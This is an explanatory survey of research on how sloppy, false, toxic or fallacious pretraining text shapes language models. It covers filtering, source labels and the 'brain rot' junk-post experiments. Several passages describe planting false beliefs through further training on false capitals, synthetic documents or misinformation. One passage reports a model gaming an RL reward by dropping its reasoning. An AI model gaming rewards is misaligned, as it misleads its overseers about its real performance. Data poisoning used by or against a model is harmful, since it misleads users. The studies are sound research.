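Mohri and colleagues think large models can keep good and bad text apart internally, and they illustrate this with a much simpler model. It has to learn several tasks whose inputs never overlap, using a limited number of dimensions r. Its lowest possible error is

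σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ᵨ + noise

where each σ² measures how much one independent component of the combined tasks contributes, from largest to smallest, and ρ is the number of components. A model with too few dimensions has to give up the smallest components. Once r reaches ρ, only the noise is left, and the junk tasks no longer get in the way of the useful ones.

The researchers repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb to estimate when filtering might stop helping in practice. They used samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. At 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text after about one pass with the smallest sample, three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes.

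They extended these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, once by assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once by assuming four passes over the text. Under both assumptions, a model trained on all of Common Crawl would outperform one trained on RefinedWeb at roughly 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the paper's estimate for the largest known training runs, about 5 × 10²⁶. The paper also cites a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

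That is a long extrapolation, since the full collection is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample Mohri and colleagues tested. The extrapolation also applies only to RefinedWeb's rules, and a classifier as strict as DCLM's could have a different crossing point. They expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is the bottleneck. They did not test mixture-of-experts or post-trained models.

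### Odd text and wrong answers

None of the five filters selects for sound reasoning, so the experiment can't show directly how bad arguments affect a model. But it suggests that misspellings, odd formatting and rambling are mostly a problem for small models. Letter (b), the sloppy but sound one about the speed limit, would probably be worth keeping in a large model's training data.

Mohri and colleagues don't extend this to text that looks just like good text but gives wrong answers. They expect a model that often sees "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital, whatever its size. Unusual text changes which contexts the model encounters, while wrong answers change what follows a given context. More parameters help a model keep different kinds of context apart, but they can't help it determine which of two answers in the same context is right.

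The paper describes the second case with a simple model of prediction as a weighted vote. Each training example votes for its own answer, with more weight the more its context resembles the question. Suppose the right answer has a share P of the vote, and a filter keeps a fraction r of the votes for it and a fraction w of the votes against it. After filtering, the right answer's share is

P / (P + (1 − P) × w/r)

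A filter that keeps wrong answers half as often as right ones raises the share of right answers from 90% to about 95%, or from 50% to 67%. A filter that keeps both equally often leaves the share unchanged. One that keeps wrong answers twice as often as right ones, perhaps because they are better written, lowers the share from 50% to 33%. Filtering can therefore help or harm, and its effect is largest when the corpus is evenly divided between right and wrong answers.

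Older results in statistics also treat wrong answers as more damaging than noise. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, express the damage as a loss of effective data. If a random fraction η of the labels in a two-way classification task are flipped, D examples are worth only

D × (1 − 2η)²

clean ones. With 10% of labels flipped, the data is worth 64% of its size. With 30% it is worth 16%, and at an even split it is worth nothing. Random noise around a correct value costs less, since doubling its variance only halves the effective data. The formulas come from much simpler problems than language modeling, and they assume that errors are independent. Popular misconceptions aren't, because many people make the same mistake.

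*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested the effect of wrong answers in well-formed text by further training eight models on false statements about capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin." After 1,000 statements per country, the models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. Larger models were no more resistant on this measure, though the largest, with 48 billion parameters, used only 3 billion at a time.

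The false capitals had less influence when the models had to use them. In a guessing game, a model answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities drawn from a list of eight, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one city. With models trained on false statements, the rule chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. But it chose the correct city 3.3 to 26.4 points less often, so the false statements also caused errors with no obvious connection to them.

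Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Facebook. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, but only 24 of them were charged over deliberately lit fires. A model trained on the posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers. The count was 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

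They then wrote new passages to test the effects of the number and the wording separately. When the passages gave the correct figure of 24 but referred to arrests for arson, 58% of the model's answers repeated the arrest claim. When the passages gave the wrong figure, 183, but described the charges correctly, no answers repeated the arrest claim. A filter that checked only figures would have kept the more misleading version. Both experiments varied whether the text was true, but not how well it argued.

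### Textbook questions and contested ones

Whether wrong answers are a practical problem depends on how common they are. Mohri and colleagues checked this on a small scale, using MMLU questions on four subjects. They searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords and had a version of GPT-5 judge whether each page supported the correct answer, refuted it, or did neither.

Far more pages supported the right answer than refuted it. In medical genetics, the least one-sided of the four subjects, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the answer and 0.23 refuted it. In world religions, the averages were 5.89 and zero. More than 20 pages per question did neither. If each supporting or refuting page counted equally, the right answer in medical genetics would get about 92% of the vote without filtering, so a perfect filter could add only about eight percentage points.

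This is decent evidence about textbook facts, but not much evidence about contested questions. The researchers chose subjects with rare keywords and questions with agreed answers, while people argue mostly about other things. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) used 1,125 expert-labeled search results on atheism, intellectual property rights and school uniforms, of which 49.3% were in favor, 17.3% against and the rest neutral. That is fewer than three supporting pages for each opposing one, compared with at least twelve in the MMLU check.

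Search results aren't a random sample of the web, and the topics were chosen because both sides have valid arguments. But political text in training corpora also seems to cover contested topics. In one corpus that Ceron and colleagues examined, left-leaning and right-leaning documents shared 16 of their 20 most common topics. On questions like these, the vote may be close to even, which is when a filter has the most influence, and there may be no right answer to filter toward.

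Counting supporting pages also ignores how they argue. Letters (a) and (c) would count equally, although (c) is fallacious. A model learning what usually follows a story like the one in (c) would learn, from text treated as good, to draw a conclusion the story doesn't support, even if the speed limit should come down.

Nobody seems to have counted the fallacies in a pretraining corpus, but given the low cogency scores in the 2017 debate-portal study, they are probably much more common than pages with errors about medical genetics. A large model might still learn to treat careless debate as a separate kind of text, as it apparently does with shuffled pages. This should be easier with (d), which the model can recognize by its spelling, than with (c).

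### Toxic text and later correction

Bad text can also have a use that tests of the base model don't reveal. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that including some toxic text in pretraining made it easier to stop a model from producing such text later.

The researchers trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed, raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and did two training runs on each mix. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including prompts, post-training and steering. Steering means finding the directions in a model's internal activity that distinguish toxic from harmless text, then pushing the activity away from toxicity while the model writes.

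The results below are for the clean model and the one trained on 10% 4chan data. An automatic tool scored toxicity from 0 to 100 on responses to prompts about minority groups and other subjects. Loss on ordinary web text measures how much each method reduces general ability.

| Method | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
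| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Training on good responses | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With every correction method it became less toxic than the clean model, although the difference was small after training on good responses. Weak steering worked better on the 4chan model than strong steering did on the clean one, and it reduced general ability much less. Strong steering nearly eliminated the 4chan model's toxicity but made its predictions considerably worse. Beyond 10% 4chan data, the benefit of steering began to shrink.

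Li and colleagues attribute this to how the model represents toxicity. In a toy experiment, they found that rare features overlap more with other features inside a model. A model that has seen little toxic text may therefore mix its representation of toxicity with unrelated features, so that suppressing toxicity disturbs them too. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly better from the internal activity of a model trained with 25% 4chan data than from that of the clean model.

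The experiment varied the source of the text, and with it toxicity, topic, register and the total amount of training. 4chan surely contains many bad arguments, but nobody measured them or their effect on reasoning. A model may also need training on fallacies to form a clear representation of them. But the same method might work less well for fallacies, because a fallacy depends on how sentences relate, while abuse often shows in a few words.

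False statements can also be harder to correct than they appear. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced true statements about capitals with false ones and later trained the same model on the true ones. The model then preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the guessing game was 10.8%, slightly worse than chance. A model trained only on true statements reached 88.4% after the same correction. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually do on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

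## How a model weighs conflicting arguments during training

The web usually contains both true and false statements on a subject, along with arguments of varying quality. Next-token training has no step that determines which are right. The model learns how likely each continuation is in each kind of context, so its answer to a disputed question depends on how often each position appears in the corpus and which documents the question resembles.

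### What a model learns when documents disagree

Suppose many documents contain the same unfinished sentence. A fraction q of them complete it with answer A, and the rest with answer B. If a model gives A the probability p, its average loss at that point is

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

The training loss is lowest when the probability the model gives a claim equals the share of documents that make it. If 70% of the documents say A, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%, whether or not A is true.

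Documents usually differ before they reach the disputed point, though, and a model can lower its loss by using those differences. A rough way to write this is as a mixture:

P(answer | context) = Σ P(source type | context) × P(answer | source type)

Suppose newspapers say A 90% of the time and forum posts say it 30% of the time. If the context fits both equally well, the model gives A a probability of 60%. If misspellings in the context make a forum post 90% likely, that probability drops to 36%, even though the model's knowledge of newspapers and forums hasn't changed. Several experiments suggest that real models do something similar, though they don't keep a tidy list of source types.

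*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) treats the frequencies in a corpus as a prior, a starting assumption that the prompt has to outweigh. In its analysis, a model can give a wrong answer because that answer often appeared near the words of the question in training, even when the prompt includes the detail that rules it out.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

It also matters whether the wrong documents agree with each other. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random, and a problem could go wrong in 12 ways on average. In another, a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem.

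The usual test is to check whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. This is misleading when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and five errors 0.1 each. The correct answer wins all five comparisons, yet half of the probability is on errors, just as half of the corpus is wrong. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the errors:

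share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in this corpus scores 50%, so a higher score means training favored the correct answer.

| Parameters | Random errors: comparisons won | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
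| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these models gave correct answers a 59.0% share of probability, nine points above their frequency. The usual comparison makes this advantage look about four times as large. The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they favored errors, because small models also assign probability to answers that never appeared in training. In a related test, the smallest model scored only 64.1% even after training on a corpus with no errors.

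When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any model size. The scores were slightly below 50%, largely because the wrong solutions were a little shorter and models tend to assign higher probabilities to shorter strings. Among solutions of equal length, the scores were 46.7% to 49.3%. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters also scored about 50%.

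Models then favor the more frequent rule. When the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, models favored it in 72% of comparisons, and when it produced 80%, they favored it in 90%. Random errors swayed models much less, even in large numbers. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer still had a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give.

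Krestnikov originally explained the results by compression. Minimizing the training loss is equivalent to finding a short code for the text. Random errors lengthen that code because the model has to memorize each one, while a consistent rule adds little. His main evidence was that the correct answer won 47% of comparisons when there was one false rule and 79% when the corpus used one of two false rules at random. But the correct answer's share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The extra wins came from splitting the wrong answers into two groups.

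Another experiment gave a single false rule more and more constants to store, which should have made the rule take more space to encode. The share of correct answers didn't rise there either. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim and now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as something they measured. Even with the simplest rule in that test, the correct answer's share was 55.6%, so models do favor the correct answer over some consistent errors. He has no explanation for why they did so in this case.

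The correct answer's share did depend on whether the model could predict which error would appear. In models with 418 million parameters or more, it was about 55% to 57% when the errors in the corpus were random, but between 43% and 45% when the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error. The correct answer still scored higher than the particular error in the corpus, and the lower share might only mean that the model was less sure of the arithmetic.

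Nearly all of this evidence comes from math problems. Krestnikov also ran a test on Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently so that every "France" became "Japan," and the models again showed no preference for the true version. Neither experiment included anything like a public debate.

A talking point, meaning a short argument that many people repeat, would behave like the consistent false rule only under certain conditions:

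- People who get the question wrong would have to get it wrong in the same way, so that the conclusion is predictable from the question.
- The talking point would have to be about as common as the better argument in similar contexts.
- Style and source would have to be similar too, or the model could use them to keep the two arguments apart.
- The rest of the corpus would have to offer little that contradicts it.

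Popular talking points surely meet the first condition. The second is plausible for contested questions, even after developers remove duplicates. The third and fourth are more doubtful. The only alternatives to a false factoring rule in Krestnikov's corpus are the correct solutions, while a talking point about crime appears in real training data alongside statistics, court reports and people making fun of it.

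*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence for the fourth condition. The researchers further trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents that all supported one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. If the claim was conceivable, such as one about a golfer's decision in 2022, the model used it in related tasks and defended it in debates. The effect was less robust for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The documents included background and reasoning that supported the claim, but the researchers varied how plausible the claim was, not how well the documents argued for it.

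Some fallacies may be closer to a false rule than any single talking point. The hasty generalization in letter (c) draws a conclusion about everybody from one vivid incident, and the same reasoning could be applied to an incident about dogs or landlords. Calculation slips lead to many different wrong answers, but so many people commit the same fallacies that the fallacies have names. If the math results carry over, ordinary carelessness would partly cancel out in a large corpus and common fallacies would not.

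Scattering errors can also help when a model must give one answer, because the correct answer can be the most likely one without having more than half of the probability. When Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models always wrote the most likely next token, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the false rule.

### Formal text and sloppy text

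Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether a text's style affects which of two conflicting facts a model adopts. They invented 1,000 people and made up two conflicting versions of each person's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. One version appeared in five short biographies written in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other in five written in a different style, such as a novel's.

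The researchers further trained Llama 2 7B, a base model, on both versions and tested it with short, plain statements of the facts. Their preference score is the percentage of statements for which the model gave the first style's version a higher probability than the second's. A model with no preference would score 50%.

Newspaper style scored 63.9% against novels and 60.7% against social media. Scientific reports did almost as well against those two styles and were about even with newspapers. Correct spelling scored 59.5% against text with errors such as "hiyer edukashun." The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test statements were written like a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching the style of the question.

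These effects were modest and uneven. The score for newspapers over novels was 80.1% on birth dates but 55.0% on employers, and correct spelling made no clear difference for a person's major. The preference for newspapers over social media also appeared in two Chinese models and in Pythia, a family of open research models. In Pythia, it grew with model size.

Li and colleagues think that models learn these preferences from how well each kind of text agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they added invented newspaper names to the biographies and divided the newspapers into two groups. For some people, they also added unsourced biographies, most of which agreed with the first group. The model then favored the first group's facts about other people too, although no unsourced biographies supported those facts. When the unsourced biographies were split evenly between the two groups,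 the model had almost no preference.

The same method also changed the model's preference between styles. Its preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when the extra biographies supported both equally often, and reversed when they supported novels nine times out of ten. So the model seems to have learned to treat formal style as a sign that a text agrees with other text, and new training can change this. Because the experiments used further training on artificial biographies, they don't directly show how the preference arises in pretraining.

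Other evidence suggests a weaker effect. Slocum and colleagues found that a source's apparent credibility barely affected whether a model adopted a false claim, though lay language reduced adoption somewhat.

Letters (b) and (c) both support a lower speed limit. But suppose a polished letter like (c) claimed that braking distance grows in direct proportion to speed, while (b), with its usual misspellings, said that it grows with the square of speed. With no other evidence, a model would probably lean slightly toward the polished letter's claim, which is wrong. A real corpus would also include physics textbooks, which agree with (b).

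The biographies contain facts but no reasons, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of fallacies. On contested questions, polished writing may be an unreliable sign even of what most other documents say, because well-edited newspapers take opposite sides.

### Guessing who is writing

Style is one clue to the kind of person who wrote a text, and a model may combine many such clues. Interest in this idea grew partly out of *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was designed to detect "imitative falsehoods," wrong answers that models give because people often write them. According to the paper, larger models were unlikely to solve the problem, and the larger models of the day were generally less truthful. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a follow-up that found the trend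 reversing at larger sizes.

Joshi and colleagues propose that models group authors into personas, clusters of writers whose text has features in common. The US public health agency, the BBC and *The New York Times* write about different things, but they share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model could infer from these features that a text comes from a cluster of truthful writers, then continue it truthfully even on a subject where it has rarely seen that source. This could explain why a model would give the true answer to a question that most people get wrong, which is hard to explain by how often each answer appears in the training data.

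One study tested this on Alpaca, an early assistant built on one of Meta's base models. Using only Alpaca's internal activity as it processed a question, before it had written any of the answer, a simple classifier could predict whether the answer would be truthful with up to about 70% accuracy, which is better than guessing.

The researchers then trained Alpaca on true answers to most of the *TruthfulQA* questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% afterward. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so practice in answering questions can't explain the gain.

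The result is less impressive on a separate set of 83 misconceptions. Human raters found 54% of the answers truthful before training on true answers and 59% afterward, a difference well within the margin of error. Training on false answers still clearly reduced truthfulness, to 31%. The paper acknowledges that many *TruthfulQA* questions contain a false assumption. "No" is therefore often the right reply, and Alpaca may partly have learned to give it.

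In a more controlled experiment, a tiny model learned from equations that each began with an invented author's name. Each arithmetic symbol had a true meaning and a false one. In one corpus, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. After training on it, the model completed a truthful author's equations with the true meanings, even for a symbol it had never seen that author use. The model mostly lacked this ability when trained on another corpus, where each author was truthful about a different set of symbols.

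Joshi and colleagues also found both the true and the false answer in the model's internal activity, whichever author it was imitating. The model apparently computed both answers and then selected one. This may be why a small amount of later training can make a model more truthful, since the training only has to change which answer the model selects.

For reasoning, the corresponding cluster would be people who argue carefully. A model could learn to recognize them only if people who argue well about one subject tend to argue well about others, and if their writing shows it. The first condition is doubtful, because someone can argue rigorously about braking distances and badly about immigration. Writing with that kind of inconsistency would resemble the second corpus of equations more than the first. The question remains open because the experiments varied truth but not the quality of argument.

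More recent work applies the idea to assistants. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a "persona selection model" from Marks and colleagues, in which a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the assistant as a patchwork of many speakers whose values it inherits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions linked to character traits form early in pretraining and still work after post-training, which supports the general picture. If these accounts are right, post-training could steer an assistant toward the careful writers in its corpus only if the model had learned to distinguish them from the careless ones.

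### Labels that tell a model where text comes from

Developers can state the source of a text in the training data instead of leaving the model to guess it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model then learns to discount a source that has often been wrong. They gave famous people random aliases and further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases (for example, "xyz" means Cleopatra) and on questions and answers about them.

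Each definition began with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. Definitions with the first string always matched the answers, while those with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second string might give "abc" as an alias for Socrates when the answers described someone else. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, using the same strings but no questions, so only the string indicated which definitions were reliable. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable string.

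The difference was small but statistically clear, and it first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters. In a test that asked directly for the person's name, definitions with a new string worked even better than those with the reliable string, and this result remains unexplained.

When the researchers lowered the strings' reliability to 95%, the model relied more on the string than on the evidence. It absorbed wrong definitions from the good source more than right definitions from the bad one. If arguments work the same way, a fallacy in a respected newspaper could influence a model more than a sound argument on a disreputable forum.

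Models show a similar preference when sources conflict inside a prompt, without further training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

Labels can also help a model store useful facts when much of its training data is junk. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of knowledge a model stores per parameter when it trains on biographies of invented people. In the test with junk, an eighth of the training tokens came from a useful set of biographies, and the rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared only rarely.

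With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk reduced the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Longer training recovered most of the loss. After 1,000 exposures, capacity was lower by a factor of only 1.3 than with 100 exposures and no junk. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography, with no explanation of what it meant, reduced the loss to a factor of 2 at 100 exposures and eliminated it at 300.

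"Junk" in this experiment means grammatical text full of random facts, with no arguments and nothing that contradicts the useful text. The researchers also tried junk about only 1,000 people, repeated many times in different wording, and found no loss of capacity. By analogy, a talking point that appears a million times would take up very little of a model's memory. It could still compete with the right answer, as the false rule did in Krestnikov's experiments, but a measure of capacity wouldn't detect that kind of harm.

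Labels help on real web text too. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the names out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. After 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for one trained without domain names. Training without the names took 240 billion tokens to reach the higher score.

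Replacing each domain name with a random string worked equally well, so the benefit came from knowing which pages came from the same site rather than from the names. The names did allow the researchers to steer the finished model. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when a trivia site's address preceded each question and 53.6% when 4chan's did. Only the implied source differed, much as in the mixture formula.

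*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of label on FineWeb-Edu pages. Adding either full web addresses or detailed quality scores let a model reach in 60 billion tokens the performance that otherwise took 100 billion. Scores rounded to a whole number and placed before the text made no difference, perhaps because FineWeb-Edu had already dropped everything below 3, leaving only three levels.

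### Can labels replace filtering?

Labels can replace some filtering of text that is merely unhelpful, particularly when good text is scarce. But they don't save compute, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the model with labels still processed eight times as much text as one trained only on the useful biographies. A developer with limited compute would do better to remove the junk, if a filter could identify it.

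A model can also become too dependent on labels. When Gao and colleagues kept domain names in the training data until the end of training, the model's average score without them fell to 50.3%, well below that of a model trained the ordinary way. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial grammars, that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden source of a text from a short context. This could affect how models handle users' questions, which are often short and come without labels.

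The larger difficulty with arguments is that a label has to describe the reasoning. A domain name identifies the publisher, and a newspaper publishes good and bad columns under the same domain name. All four speed-limit letters could appear on one page of the council's website. Labels based on quality scores would have the same weaknesses as the scores, so (c) might get a better label than (b).

*Introspective X Training* uses more flexible labels. A language model rates each document on style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, then writes a critique of one or two sentences. Models trained with the critique placed before each document scored 2.6 points higher on average than models trained with other forms of feedback. The gains from labeling were largest in math and code, where quality is easier to judge than in argumentative writing.

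None of the five ratings covers whether a conclusion follows from its reasons, but a critic could in principle point out that a letter generalizes from a single driver. Training on the letter and critique together would pair the fallacy with an explanation of what is wrong with it, while a filter would only remove the letter. The critic would first have to recognize the fallacy, and the models in *ArgBench* were unreliable at that. A critique that praised (c) for clear reasoning could do more harm than no label.

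## What training on poor or sound arguments does to reasoning

A model trained on bad arguments might learn only their conclusions, just as it might learn the wrong capital for a country. Or it might learn to argue the same way, and so reason worse about other subjects. The best-known evidence for such a general decline comes from training models on social media posts, many of which probably contain no argument. Most experiments that use arguments have tried to improve models, either by training them on valid arguments or by showing them fallacies labeled as such.

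### Junk posts and science questions

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether junk text does lasting damage to models that already work as assistants. They used Llama 3 8B and three Qwen models. They put each model through continual pretraining on posts from Twitter (now X), then trained it briefly on instructions and answers so that it would still respond normally to questions.

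The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, which doesn't depend on content, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. Comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and at most 500 such reactions.

For the content definition, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled each post as junk or high-quality. Under its instructions, junk included conspiracy theories, unsupported assertions, clickbait, misinformation, spam, very brief posts without context and boasts about one's lifestyle. High-quality content included accurate information, thoughtful analysis and clear reasoning.

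The content definition is closer to bad argument, but not very close. A post could count as junk because the writer was showing off a vacation, and a polished fallacy like letter (c), cut to the length of a post, might well count as high-quality. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched those of three human raters on 76% of a sample where guessing would be right half the time.

Every training set had about 1.22 million tokens, roughly ten novels' worth of text, so the amount of text can't explain differences in the results. Each model went through its training set three times. The main reasoning test was ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the school science test, with instructions to think step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

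| Model | Before the posts | Long, less popular posts | Short, popular posts | High-quality content | Junk content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 89.7 |

Under the engagement definition, Llama 3 scored 14.9 points lower after the junk than after the comparison posts. (The paper's abstract gives 74.9 for the comparison group, but its later experiments use 72.1.) The Qwen models lost about 4 to 7 points. Llama 3 scored in between when trained on mixtures of the two groups, with 71.2 at 20% junk, 69.3 at 50% and 64.1 at 80%.

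The pattern was different when junk was defined by content. Llama 3's score stayed at about 77 even when 80% of the posts were junk, and fell to 67.7 only when all of them were. Even then, the scores of two of the Qwen models changed too little to distinguish from chance on a test of 1,172 questions. If unsupported assertions taught a model to reason badly, one would expect at least a small effect at 80%.

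Llama 3 also got worse at finding and combining details in long documents. On the RULER test, it scored 89.7 after training on the long, less popular posts and 71.0 after the short, popular ones. When junk was defined by content, it scored 93.8 after the control posts and 86.2 after the junk. Xing and colleagues also report that answers became less safe and showed "dark traits", but those results were erratic. On a personality test, Llama 3's psychopathy score was 25.8 after training on no content junk, 9.3 after 80% junk and 46.1 after 100%.

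### Missing steps rather than faulty ones

Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort Llama 3's wrong answers by how the reasoning failed. The main problem was what they call thought-skipping, where the model answered without reasoning, reasoned without a plan, or listed steps that it never carried out. The remaining errors were wrong logic and wrong facts.

The paper gives a breakdown for short, popular posts and for posts selected only because they were short. It reports percentages, which convert to these numbers of wrong answers:

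| Type of failure | Short posts | Short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 120 | 375 |
| No plan | 144 | 53 |
| Unfinished plan | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong logic | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong facts | 134 | 59 |
| Total | 402 | 501 |

Of the model's 501 wrong answers after training on the popular junk, 375 contained no reasoning and only 8 involved faulty logic. So the model had mostly stopped working through problems, and there is little sign that it had learned to reason badly. Some bad reasoning could be hidden, though, because answers without written steps can't show it.

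Skipped steps are roughly what one would expect from this text, since short posts rarely show a chain of reasoning and a model trained to continue them learns to stop early. Models can also learn to skip steps without any junk text. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a case from reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. A model trained on a single example earned a high reward for giving only the final answer. Within 58 training steps, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46. Its accuracy on Math 500, a set of math problems, fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

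Training on the worked solutions in *Shape of Thought*, however, improved reasoning even though their answers were wrong. Together, these results suggest that test scores depend heavily on whether the training examples show any working, and perhaps less on whether all of it is right. So a long, badly argued essay might do less harm to these scores than a page of one-line jokes.

### Short text, popular text or any new text

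Junk posts under the engagement definition were short and the comparison posts were long, so length might explain the drop. Xing and colleagues tested the two parts of the definition separately on Llama 3. When they selected posts by length alone, the ARC-Challenge score was 10.0 points lower after training on short posts than on long ones. When they selected by popularity alone, it was 16.6 points lower after training on posts with more than 500 reactions than on posts with none. On tests with long documents, post length mattered more, with a difference of 16.9 points against 13.7 for popularity.

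Popularity therefore seems to have an effect of its own, and it isn't obvious why. In this collection of posts, popularity didn't correlate strongly with length or with the content label. Repetition can't explain the drop either, because the short, popular posts contained fewer duplicates than their comparison group. They were also more negative in tone and referred to the writer more often, but the researchers treat these differences only as possible causes.

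Further training on almost anything can also lower a model's scores. The paper's appendix includes a run on C4, a corpus of ordinary web pages, with the same number of tokens and the same later training. Llama 3's ARC-Challenge score fell from 77.2 to 66.6 after training on C4, and to 66.8 after training on randomly chosen posts. So about half of the 20-point drop after training on short, popular posts would have happened with ordinary web pages too.

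On this test, posts that GPT-4o-mini had labeled as junk for their content did no more damage than ordinary web pages from C4. Llama 3 scored 67.7 after training on the posts, slightly higher than after C4. The posts did somewhat more damage on long documents, where Llama 3 scored 86.2 after training on them and 90.3 after C4.

The size of the effect also depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The researchers varied the rate using the engagement definition of junk and questions that Llama 3 answered without written reasoning. The model originally scored 47.5 on these questions. At a tenth of the usual rate, it scored 46.3 after training on junk and 50.4 after training on the comparison posts. At ten times the usual rate, it scored 25.2 after junk, about what guessing would give, and 37.0 after the comparison posts. Junk led to the lower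 score each time, but at the low rate that score was only about a point below the original.

Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, lost 5 points after training on short, popular posts. That run had no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from the posts themselves. The result is compatible with the finding by Mohri and colleagues that larger models could eventually benefit from shuffled pages, because their models trained on ordinary text at the same time.

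### How lasting is the damage?

Xing and colleagues tried to repair Llama 3 after training it on short, popular posts. They first gave it more instruction training, using up to 50,000 examples from the dataset behind the Alpaca assistant. The largest set had ten times as many examples as the main experiment used and 4.8 times as many tokens as the posts. The model's ARC-Challenge score was still 17.3 points below the original, compared with 20 points before this training. On long documents, the gap shrank much more, from 23 points to 9. Further training on C4 helped less than instruction training.

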